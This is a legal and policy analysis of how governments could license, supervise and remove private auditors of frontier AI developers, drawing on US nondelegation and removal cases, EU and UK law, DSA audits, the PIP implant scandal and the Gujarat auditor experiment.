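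She also rejected the argument that a broad grant of power to an agency and heavy reliance on a private company could be unlawful together when each was lawful alone. This helps the FRONTIER Act bill, which would give the Under Secretary wide discretion and private verifiers a large role.

The test sets a low standard for supervision, because it requires only that the agency have the power to say no, even if it lacks the staff or the will to do so. The FAA's arrangement with Boeing would probably have passed, since the agency could take back any plan it had delegated. Some judges would drop even this requirement. The law firm Venable (2025) notes that Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted in a separate opinion whether the private nondelegation doctrine was viable at all.

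### The horseracing cases

The FCC's contractor only made projections, but courts disagree about whether private bodies may investigate and punish. That dispute now centers on horseracing. In 2020 Congress passed a law putting a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety, with oversight by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's choice.

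The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held the Act unconstitutional for this reason in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuit courts both accept that this fixed the problem with rulemaking.

The Fifth and Sixth Circuits still disagree about enforcement by the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. The Authority can issue subpoenas, conduct searches, levy fines and sue for injunctions without asking the FTC first. Anyone it punishes can have the case heard afresh by an administrative judge and then by the FTC. The Sixth Circuit considers the scheme lawful because the FTC can review penalties and can control enforcement by changing the rules. The Fifth Circuit holds that the Authority needs the FTC's agreement before it acts.

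In mid-2025 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals courts' rulings and told them to reconsider in the light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth and Fifth Circuits each reached the same conclusion as before. The Sixth Circuit ruled on 17 December 2025, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). In the Fifth Circuit, Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) again declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional on 11 June 2026, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The Eighth Circuit had yet to rule again, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*. The Act remained in force, although an injunction still blocked the Authority from enforcing it in Louisiana. *Off to the Races* (2026), a July note from the law firm FBT Gibbons, predicted that the dispute would return to the Supreme Court. Until the justices settle it, a developer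 that objected to a private AI enforcer would have good reason to sue in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's ruling is binding.

### Who may dismiss the supervisors

A legislature can avoid the private nondelegation doctrine by making the licensing or auditing body part of the government, but then the rules on appointing and dismissing federal officials apply. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, is nominally a private corporation, but Congress created it and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

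The SEC could dismiss a board member only for good cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the president could dismiss an SEC commissioner only for cause too. By five votes to four, the justices held that these two layers of protection together left the president without real control. They struck down the board members' protection but let the board continue operating, so the SEC can now dismiss board members at will.

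The horseracing Authority avoided these rules because the Fifth Circuit found it was not a government entity. The trial judge had noted that the government neither created it nor appoints its directors. An IVO set up by private investors would be in the same position, while a national AI audit board whose members were chosen by the Secretary of Commerce would be much more like the PCAOB.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ended FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal without cause. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, the only grounds the statute allows. Six of the nine justices held that he could do so, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of commissions like the FTC. Chief Justice John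 Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises that power for him.

A federal agency that licensed AI auditors, wrote rules for them and fined developers would be doing the same kind of work. The president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, whatever the statute said, even for withdrawing the licence of an auditor he favoured. This would not invalidate the FRONTIER Act, because its Under Secretary belongs to an ordinary department and never had protection from dismissal. But Congress can no longer expect an independent commission to shield those powers from the president better than a department would.

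Roberts argued that presidential control lets voters know whom to blame, and that agencies shielded from the president often become more subservient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the ruling "grievously wrong" in her dissent (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve is an exception, at least for now. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, a 5–4 majority left Lisa Cook on the Fed's board of governors. Texas Public Radio reports that she may stay until the lower courts resolve her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) goes further, reading the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". That tradition goes back to the first national banks,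 and a new AI agency could not claim anything like it.

Congress has more freedom to limit the president's power to remove members of a body that only gathers information. Roberts cited an earlier case that distinguished executive powers from those "of an investigative and informative nature" that merely help Congress to legislate. The members of a commission that studied AI auditors and reported to Congress, without licensing or punishing anyone, might therefore keep their protection from removal. The court also left open how far Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. Before *Slaughter*, the exception for inferior officers covered only those with limited duties and no policymaking authority. It might cover an official who inspects auditors, but probably not a board that sets audit standards.

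The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. These rules would restrain a commission from acting rashly but would do little about neglect, since a president who wanted no supervision could dismiss enough members to prevent a quorum. Drafters also have to consider that a court might strike down a clause protecting members from dismissal. The Supreme Court's practice has been to remove the clause and leave the agency its powers, so the president could end up with a more powerful agency than Congress meant him to control.

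*Slaughter* concerns the federal executive only. A state can still give its AI supervisor a protected term if its own constitution allows.

### The Meroni doctrine in the European Union

The European Court of Justice set a comparable rule in 1958, in a dispute over scrap metal. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme that subsidised imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged an order to pay the scheme's levy, and the court ruled in the company's favour.

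The judges held that an institution cannot delegate powers it does not have, and that the duties that bind the institution, such as giving reasons, also bind the delegate. The institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and it must be able to check their use strictly against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate would then make policy and the institution would have given up its responsibility.

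Many lawyers took this to mean that EU agencies could have almost no discretion. The Court of Justice relaxed the rule in its 2014 short-selling judgment (Case C-270/12). Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. An EU regulation lets the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict the practice in an emergency, and the United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that this gave the agency too much discretion.

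The court upheld the power because the regulation limited it closely. ESMA could act only against a threat to orderly markets or financial stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult the body that monitors risks to the financial system and review its measures at least every three months. A court could check whether ESMA had met these conditions. The EU could probably lawfully give an agency the power to restrict an AI model in an emergency if it set similar limits.

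The relaxation may not extend to private firms such as auditors, because the judges pointed out that the bodies in *Meroni* were private, whereas EU legislation had created ESMA.

### Contracting out and judicial review in the United Kingdom

The UK Parliament can give a public function to almost anyone by passing an Act, but a minister who wants to hand over an existing statutory function without a new Act faces legal limits. Under the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994, the minister may do this by an order that both Houses approve, if civil servants could already perform the function on the minister's behalf. The authorisation can last up to ten years, and the minister can revoke it at any time. The minister can also still perform the function personally, and the law generally treats the outside body's actions as the minister's own.

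The 1994 Act excludes judicial functions, functions that necessarily affect individual liberty, and the making of subordinate legislation. With some exceptions, it also excludes powers to enter, search or seize property. A minister could therefore hire a firm to assess applications from AI auditors, but would normally need a new Act to let the firm search a developer's offices.

Courts will sometimes review a private body's decisions as if it were a public authority. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that it could review the Takeover Panel, which then had no statutory powers, because the panel performed a public function and government regulation supported its decisions. In *Aga Khan*, six years later, the same court refused to review disciplinary decisions by the Jockey Club, which controlled British racing, because the club's power over owners came from their agreement to its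 rules. On this reasoning, an AI developer that hired an auditor voluntarily would usually have to rely on its contract, but one that legally needed the auditor's approval would have a good case for judicial review.

### Three designs for AI auditing

An auditor that only reports its findings would probably be lawful in the United States, the EU and Britain. The FRONTIER Act's IVOs are close to this model, since only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict an AI model. The European Commission likewise keeps the power to decide when its AI Office appoints outside experts. In Britain, Parliament could require developers to hire auditors without contracting out any minister's function.

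Lawyers would be more likely to disagree about the auditor's access to the company. The Fifth Circuit objected to private subpoenas and searches, so a US statute that let an auditor compel evidence on its own authority would be at risk of being struck down there. A safer law would have the auditor request the evidence and the government penalise a refusal. A law that punished developers simply for ignoring an auditor's recommendations would be open to a similar objection, because the recommendations would in effect be orders.

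A law that requires an auditor's approval before release is much harder to defend in the United States, because the auditor's refusal would keep a product off the market. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning suggests that such a law might be valid if developers could appeal promptly and fully to a public agency. The Fifth Circuit would probably require the agency to agree before the refusal took effect. Drafters could satisfy both courts by having the auditor recommend approval and the agency grant it.

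Governments should be careful about deadlines after which a private body's decision counts as approved. The FCC's rules "deemed" its charge approved after 14 days, but the Supreme Court relied on the fact that the FCC had already reviewed and published the figures. It did not decide whether an agency can approve a private decision by saying nothing.

European law already lets private firms certify some products, including many medical devices, before sale. National authorities designate these firms, and legislation sets the requirements they apply. Certifying frontier AI this way would be more difficult because the requirements leave so much to judgment. If the EU adopted the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, and let a private firm make the final decision, it would be delegating the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids. In Britain, Parliament could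 create such an auditor by statute, and courts would probably review its refusals.

A body that writes binding standards could survive a legal challenge in the United States if an agency can reject and rewrite its standards, as the FTC now can in horseracing. An agency could also adopt one published version of a private standard as its own rule. Binding developers in advance to every future version would be riskier, since the private body could then change the law without the agency's consent. In the EU, private organisations write technical standards at the Commission's request, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply with the law. The Commission controls this effect by deciding whether to publish a reference to the standard. In Britain, a minister could not contract out the making of regulations under the 1994 Act, so Parliament would have to legislate to allow it.

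Who sits on the standards body also affects whether it would survive a challenge in an American court. The 1936 coal case was decided partly on the ground that producers were making rules for their competitors. In the horseracing litigation, a similar complaint failed because the challengers had not shown that the Authority's directors had a financial interest in regulating their rivals. If employees of the largest AI developers wrote binding standards for smaller ones, challengers could show such an interest much more easily.

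## Licensing auditors and withdrawing the licence

A public authority that decides who may audit frontier developers needs one procedure for admitting auditors and another for removing them. It has to settle what an applicant must prove, how long the permission lasts and what to do about an auditor whose work is poor. The FRONTIER Act bill and California's SB 813 both set out such procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no auditor has been admitted under either yet.

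### What an applicant must show

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an organisation applies for an IVO licence by submitting a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan describes how the applicant would judge a developer's safeguards, keep its methods current as models change, prescribe corrective action, and check that the developer had taken it. It also names any subcontractors and gives the staff's technical qualifications.

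The Under Secretary must then find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry, and that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" acceptable risk mitigation in the models the applicant assesses. No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because an auditor with no power over a developer cannot ensure anything about its models. The Under Secretary would have to read it more loosely. The bill allows for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on the decision.

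California's test is less strict. Under the law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants submit their qualifications, their proposed methods and documents that let the state's Government Operations Agency verify their claims. The agency must "consider" whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the company under assessment, so it could admit an applicant that was weak on one of these. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis of an earlier draft, described IVOs as "super-auditors" who would judge whether a model went well beyond the legal minimum. Under that draft, a state commission would have written the standards for that judgment. The final law has no such commission, and it no longer depends on the passage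 of AB 1405, the bill for a registry of auditors.

Under both measures, the authority judges competence mainly from documents, and a weak firm can copy a strong firm's plan. The authority would learn more from a practical test. It could give every applicant the same model with a few deliberately weakened safeguards, along with company records containing planted contradictions, and see what each applicant found. Neither measure requires such a test, but both let the authority add one through its application rules. The authority would have to build the test, keep it secret and replace it regularly.

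The two measures also define independence differently. California's law considers an auditor's ties to the company under assessment, while the federal bill requires independence from the industry as a whole. A firm that earns 40 per cent of its income from consulting for one AI developer could therefore qualify to audit another in California, but would probably fail under the federal bill. The stricter rule makes qualified auditors harder to find, because many of the people who can test frontier models have worked for the developers, and some still hold shares in them. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide how far to tolerate such ties. It requires IVOs to report their sources of funding and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts.

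### Conditions, renewal and removal

An authority could license an auditor for only some kinds of assessment, such as testing models for hacking ability but not for help with biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act has a single licence and deals with gaps in expertise through subcontracting. An IVO may pass part of an assessment to a specialist, who needs no licence but must follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment. The Under Secretary would see the names of the subcontractors in the original plan, but the bill does not specify whether an IVO needs approval for one it hires later.

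Neither measure sets an expiry date for the permission. An early version of the Californian bill would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Without a fixed term, the auditor doesn't have to prove regularly that it still deserves its place, so the authority has to notice a decline and prove it. A firm could keep its licence for years after its best testers left for a developer. California does at least require each IVO to report annually on its methods and on changes to its funding, its governance and the information in its application.

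SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or terminating an auditor's designation. These must take account of the auditor's failures to follow standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence. The agency decides how much weight to give each one.

The federal bill is harsher. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

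- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO has departed from the plan in a way that materially impairs its work
- a change has compromised its independence
- models that it verified have failed to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, subject to a defence
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
- it has failed to meet its duties under the Act.

Requiring revocation when an IVO's methods become obsolete seems odd, since an order to update them would usually be enough. The bill does not mention suspension, but it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when an IVO faces "corrective action or loss of license", and these could include lesser sanctions or a fixed term. The Administrative Procedure Act would also slow revocation, because it requires a federal agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to put things right, unless the breach was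 wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

| | FRONTIER Act bill | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the first audit | Under Secretary | State agency, for auditors that want the title | None | None |
| Independence | From the AI industry | From the company under assessment | Conditions in the Act | Conditions in the Act |
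| Expiry date | None | None | No licence | No licence |
| Suspension | Only if regulations add it | Yes | No procedure | No procedure |
| Removal | Compulsory on six findings | At the agency's discretion | No procedure | No procedure |

### Compulsory audits by unlicensed auditors

Illinois and the European Union both require companies to hire auditors, but neither approves the auditors first. The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so the evidence comes from the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA). A platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act. For each obligation, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion, and must recommend remedies unless the opinion is fully positive.

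The platform is the first to decide whether a firm meets the conditions for being its auditor, and no authority has to agree before the work begins. According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, serve it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the audit's result. It must also have proven expertise in risk management and the relevant technology.

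The first 19 audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI.

The auditors found fault with most of their clients. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* found negative conclusions in every first-round report except Wikipedia's. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counted the opinions on individual obligations. In the first round, 72 per cent were positive, 17 per cent positive with comments and 11 per cent negative. In the second round, which covered 23 platforms, the shares were 79, 15 and 6 per cent, but 19 of the platforms still received a negative opinion overall.

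KPMG performs some of these audits, so it has an interest in how they look. Its percentages also leave out the obligations on which an auditor declined to give an opinion, which are the critics' main complaint. In the first round, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, saying that the European Commission was investigating them and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no basis in the Act for withholding an opinion for this reason. As a result of this practice, auditors said least about the obligations that regulators already suspected had been breached.

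Holznagel also objects to the standards auditors applied. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation, so EY checked Facebook partly against Facebook's own definitions. For instance, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content, and Facebook defines "frequently" as seven or more violations in a year. EY, KPMG and Deloitte each stated that they gave no assurance on the design or operation of the algorithms. Zornetta adds that most audits relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and showed little sign of independent testing.

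X's experience with its auditors is the best argument for licensing. FTI gave opinions on matters under investigation and found that X had failed to properly assess and reduce some of its systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation, and replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions on matters under investigation, and it did so. In the second round, KPMG found no negative opinions on individual obligations for X, although X's overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

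FTI was not always strict, however. It found that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the Act requires, although the Commission had already reached the opposite view in preliminary charges. A licensing authority could have required every auditor to give an opinion on matters under investigation and to stop using its client's definitions, or lose its licence. But the authority could not have stopped X from choosing a more lenient firm unless it also had a say in changes of auditor.

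OpenAI will soon have to undergo these audits. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, and the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the additional duties apply from January 2027. OpenAI will then have to hire an auditor, which no authority will have approved. The audit will cover risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, so it will not replace an assessment of catastrophic risk. The public may also struggle to use the results. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found the risk reports so long and legalistic that the publication it appeared in built an AI tool to search them.

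### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Accreditation is a middle course between licensing every auditor and trusting the client to pick a good one. It is a formal finding, usually against an international standard, that an auditor or tester is competent. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which may not operate for profit, while several compete in the United States. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, these bodies examine a certifier's procedures, watch its staff carry out an audit, and must reassess the certifier at least every five years. Unlike accreditation, the FRONTIER Act and SB 813 provide for neither a fixed term nor direct observation of the auditor at work.

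The relevant standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42006, which the international standards bodies published in July 2025. It applies to firms that certify companies under an earlier standard, ISO/IEC 42001. That earlier standard describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews a company uses to control its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on general rules for certifiers, which forbid them to advise a client on the system they certify and require a yearly visit and full recertification every three years. It adds requirements for what the audit team must know about AI and how to calculate the number of days an audit should take.

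This kind of certificate shows that the company has an orderly management system, but not that any model is safe. An accredited certifier may also have no staff who can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack.

Accreditation is still a useful first filter. A licensing office with few staff could require it of every applicant and concentrate on what the standard leaves out. Under SB 813, California's agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, so the criteria may well incorporate ISO/IEC 42006. But the accreditation body then becomes another outside organisation for the state to supervise.

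### The PIP breast implants

Private bodies have certified medical devices in Europe for decades. In the worst failure, a certifier inspected the management system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, but missed what was in the implants. From the early 2000s, PIP filled most of them with a cheap industrial gel instead of the medical-grade gel named in its files. PIP sold its implants around the world, and an estimated 300,000 or more women received them.

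EU law required PIP to hire a "notified body", a private certifier that a national authority has designated. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, in 1997. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. PIP's employees hid the industrial gel and the related records before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records, which would have shown how much medical-grade gel PIP was buying, and never ordered tests of the implants. Its certificates allowed PIP to sell the implants throughout the EU.

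The US Food and Drug Administration inspected the factory in 2000 and sent PIP a warning letter listing serious manufacturing faults, though the letter concerned implants filled with salt water. French surgeons later reported unusually high numbers of ruptures. In March 2010 inspectors from France's medical products agency found the unauthorised gel at the factory, and the agency took the implants off the market. PIP went into liquidation the same month. In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

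With PIP insolvent, women sued TÜV Rheinland, which argued that PIP had deceived it too. In the main European ruling, *Schmitt* (Case C-219/15), the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court left it to national law to determine when a negligent notified body must compensate patients.

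National courts took a long time to agree on whether certifiers could be liable for patients' injuries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Elisabeth Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in another PIP case in 2020 that a negligent certifier could in principle be liable. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in May 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

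Liability that takes so long to establish is a weak check on an auditor's daily work, and the FRONTIER Act would remove most of it. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses arising from the catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could not sue for negligence, as they did with TÜV Rheinland. There is a case for this immunity, because few firms would audit a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it would leave the Under Secretary's power over the licence as one of the few deterrents to carelessness.

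### Fewer certifiers and a long queue

The PIP case also exposed weak supervision by the states. Each EU country designated its own notified bodies, and a manufacturer could hire one in any country and sell in every member state. A country that supervised its notified bodies loosely could therefore attract business to them, while patients elsewhere bore the risk.

The European Commission asked national authorities in 2012 to review their designations of notified bodies. A 2013 regulation required joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other countries inspect a notified body alongside its national authority. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. As the inspections went on, some bodies lost part of their designation and others left the market. The number of notified bodies fell from more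 than 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then made every notified body apply again under stricter rules. The national authority reviews the application, and a joint team inspects the applicant on site. The applicant draws up a plan to correct any faults, and a group representing all the member states gives its opinion before the national authority decides. After approving a body, the authority must visit it every year and reassess it completely at fixed intervals. TÜV Rheinland was approved under this process in 2019.

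When the EU's new medical device rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies had completed the licensing process. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for new certificates and received 1,990. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and a new one typically took 13 to 18 months to obtain. The EU feared device shortages, so in March 2023 it extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others.

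The shortage of certifiers was only part of the cause. The Regulation also required more clinical evidence, and many manufacturers applied late or sent incomplete files. But because the EU had made certification stricter while making certifiers scarce, it had to let older certificates remain valid for years longer.

The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid this by delaying the duty to retain an IVO, but the one-year countdown to that duty would start for every very large developer as soon as a single IVO was licensed. If no other applicant qualified that year, several of the world's richest companies would have to wait for the same auditor. That auditor could set its own price and would know that the Under Secretary could hardly do without it.

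### Revoking a licence because a model failed

Under the bill's most ambitious ground for revocation, an IVO loses its licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. The IVO can avoid this only by showing that it identified the failure in a report and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure occurred because the developer ignored them, not because of any deficiency in the IVO's own work.

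Like Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, this rule judges private bodies by outcomes, which is difficult because catastrophes are rare. A simple calculation shows how little an authority could learn about an auditor from visible failures.

Take an auditor with five clients, and assume that a good auditor's client suffers a visible failure in 1 per cent of years and a poor auditor's client in 5 per cent. Nobody knows the true rates, so these are assumptions for the sake of illustration. If failures are independent, the chance of five years without any failure among the five clients is

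good auditor: 0.99²⁵ ≈ 78 per cent
poor auditor: 0.95²⁵ ≈ 28 per cent.

Five clean years are 2.8 times as likely with a good auditor as with a poor one, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. An authority that began by thinking the auditor equally likely to be good or poor should, after those five years, put the chance that the auditor is good at 74 per cent. It would have to wait more than 14 clean years to reach a ratio of 20, which would be fairly strong evidence. With failure rates ten times lower, which may be more realistic for catastrophes, the five-year ratio is only 1.1.

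A single failure does not reliably distinguish a poor auditor from a good one either. On the original assumptions, a poor auditor is only about 1.9 times as likely as a good one to have exactly one failure in five years. If the authority revoked the licence after any failure, and the defence never applied, it would remove 22 per cent of good auditors within five years and keep 28 per cent of poor ones.

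Real cases would be harder to judge than this. An auditor that takes on the riskiest developers will see more failures than one with cautious clients. Under the bill's test of benefits against risks, a model can also fail without any accident. A careless auditor is less likely to find that kind of failure, because someone has to look for it. The Under Secretary would then have to repeat the judgement about risks and benefits that the bill gave to the IVO.

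The defence could also encourage an IVO to list every conceivable weakness in every report, with a long list of fixes, so that it could show it had warned of whatever went wrong. Its client would then find it harder to tell which of, say, 60 recommendations mattered.

A licensor therefore needs evidence about the work itself, which it can gather much faster. Assume again, for illustration, that it repeats ten pieces of an auditor's testing, and that each result holds up 95 per cent of the time for a good auditor and 70 per cent for a poor one. The chance that all ten hold up would be 60 per cent for the good auditor and 3 per cent for the poor one, a likelihood ratio of about 21. The licensor would learn more from a few weeks of checking than from a decade without accidents. The FRONTIER Act allows such checks by letting the Under Secretary order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate"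 an IVO's findings. Tests with planted faults, comparisons of two auditors on the same model and inspections of audit files would provide similar evidence. After a serious failure, the licensor should investigate the auditor immediately and decide whether to revoke its licence based on what the investigation finds about its methods.

### Removing one of very few auditors

Even with good evidence, an authority may hesitate to remove an auditor that it cannot easily replace. The United States has had this problem in accounting since 2002, when Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, collapsed after a conviction for obstructing the investigation into Enron. Its clients moved to the other four. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In the same year KPMG admitted to tax-shelter fraud, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution in return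 for $456 million and outside monitoring. Many observers concluded that the government could not risk reducing the number of large audit firms to three.

The market for frontier AI auditors could be smaller still. If the Under Secretary revoked an IVO's licence, its clients would have no licensed verifier, and the bill sets no grace period for finding another. A client could face penalties of up to $1 million a day even though its auditor was at fault. The remaining IVOs might lack the staff to take on the work, or have conflicts of interest that prevented it. Congress would learn of a shortage from the Comptroller General's annual report on the number and capacity of IVOs, but the clients would still need a new verifier.

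The EU's medical-device law limits the disruption when a notified body, which certifies devices, loses its designation. Its properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the device raises no safety problem and another notified body agrees in writing to take over. An AI authority could use a similar rule, with government testers checking for the most dangerous capabilities in the meantime.

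Sanctions short of withdrawing the licence also help. The authority could bar an audit firm from taking new clients, limit it to the kinds of test it does well, or make it pay for another auditor to repeat its recent work. These sanctions hurt the firm without leaving its clients without an auditor, so the firm has more reason to expect the authority to use them.

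## Deciding who chooses and pays the auditor

A licence gives the state some power over an auditor, but the client usually has more. In most audit markets, the client picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and can hire someone else the next year. Other companies also hear which auditors write harsh reports, so a reputation for leniency brings in business.

Price competition makes this worse. If the developer and the auditor both expect a favourable report, the auditor has little reason to gather expensive evidence, so it can make a profit at a fee that a careful firm can't match. This can happen without a bribe or even an explicit agreement between them.

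### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change this comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme in Gujarat has made highly polluting plants hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

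The scheme already had the safeguards a legislature would normally think of. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, when honest work at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

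The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
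- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules, and the results differed widely from the auditors' reports. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors'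 readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them. Better firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

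About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

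The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest. Honest audits changed what plants did only where the plants had reason to fear the regulator's response. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases just above the limit.

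### Which part of the package worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each change separately.

There is weaker evidence on the separate effects of accuracy bonuses and repeat checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonuses helped, though something else could have changed at the same moment. Auditors at plants under the old rules also seem to have become more accurate soon after a college repeated their work. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement under the new rules, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

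The parts of the Gujarat reform probably depend on each other. An assigned auditor can still take a side payment if nobody repeats its readings. If the client chooses the auditor, the auditor still gains from being lenient, even when some readings are repeated. If the fee is too low, even an honest auditor can't afford to do the work. A government that adopted only one part could not cite Gujarat as evidence that it would succeed.

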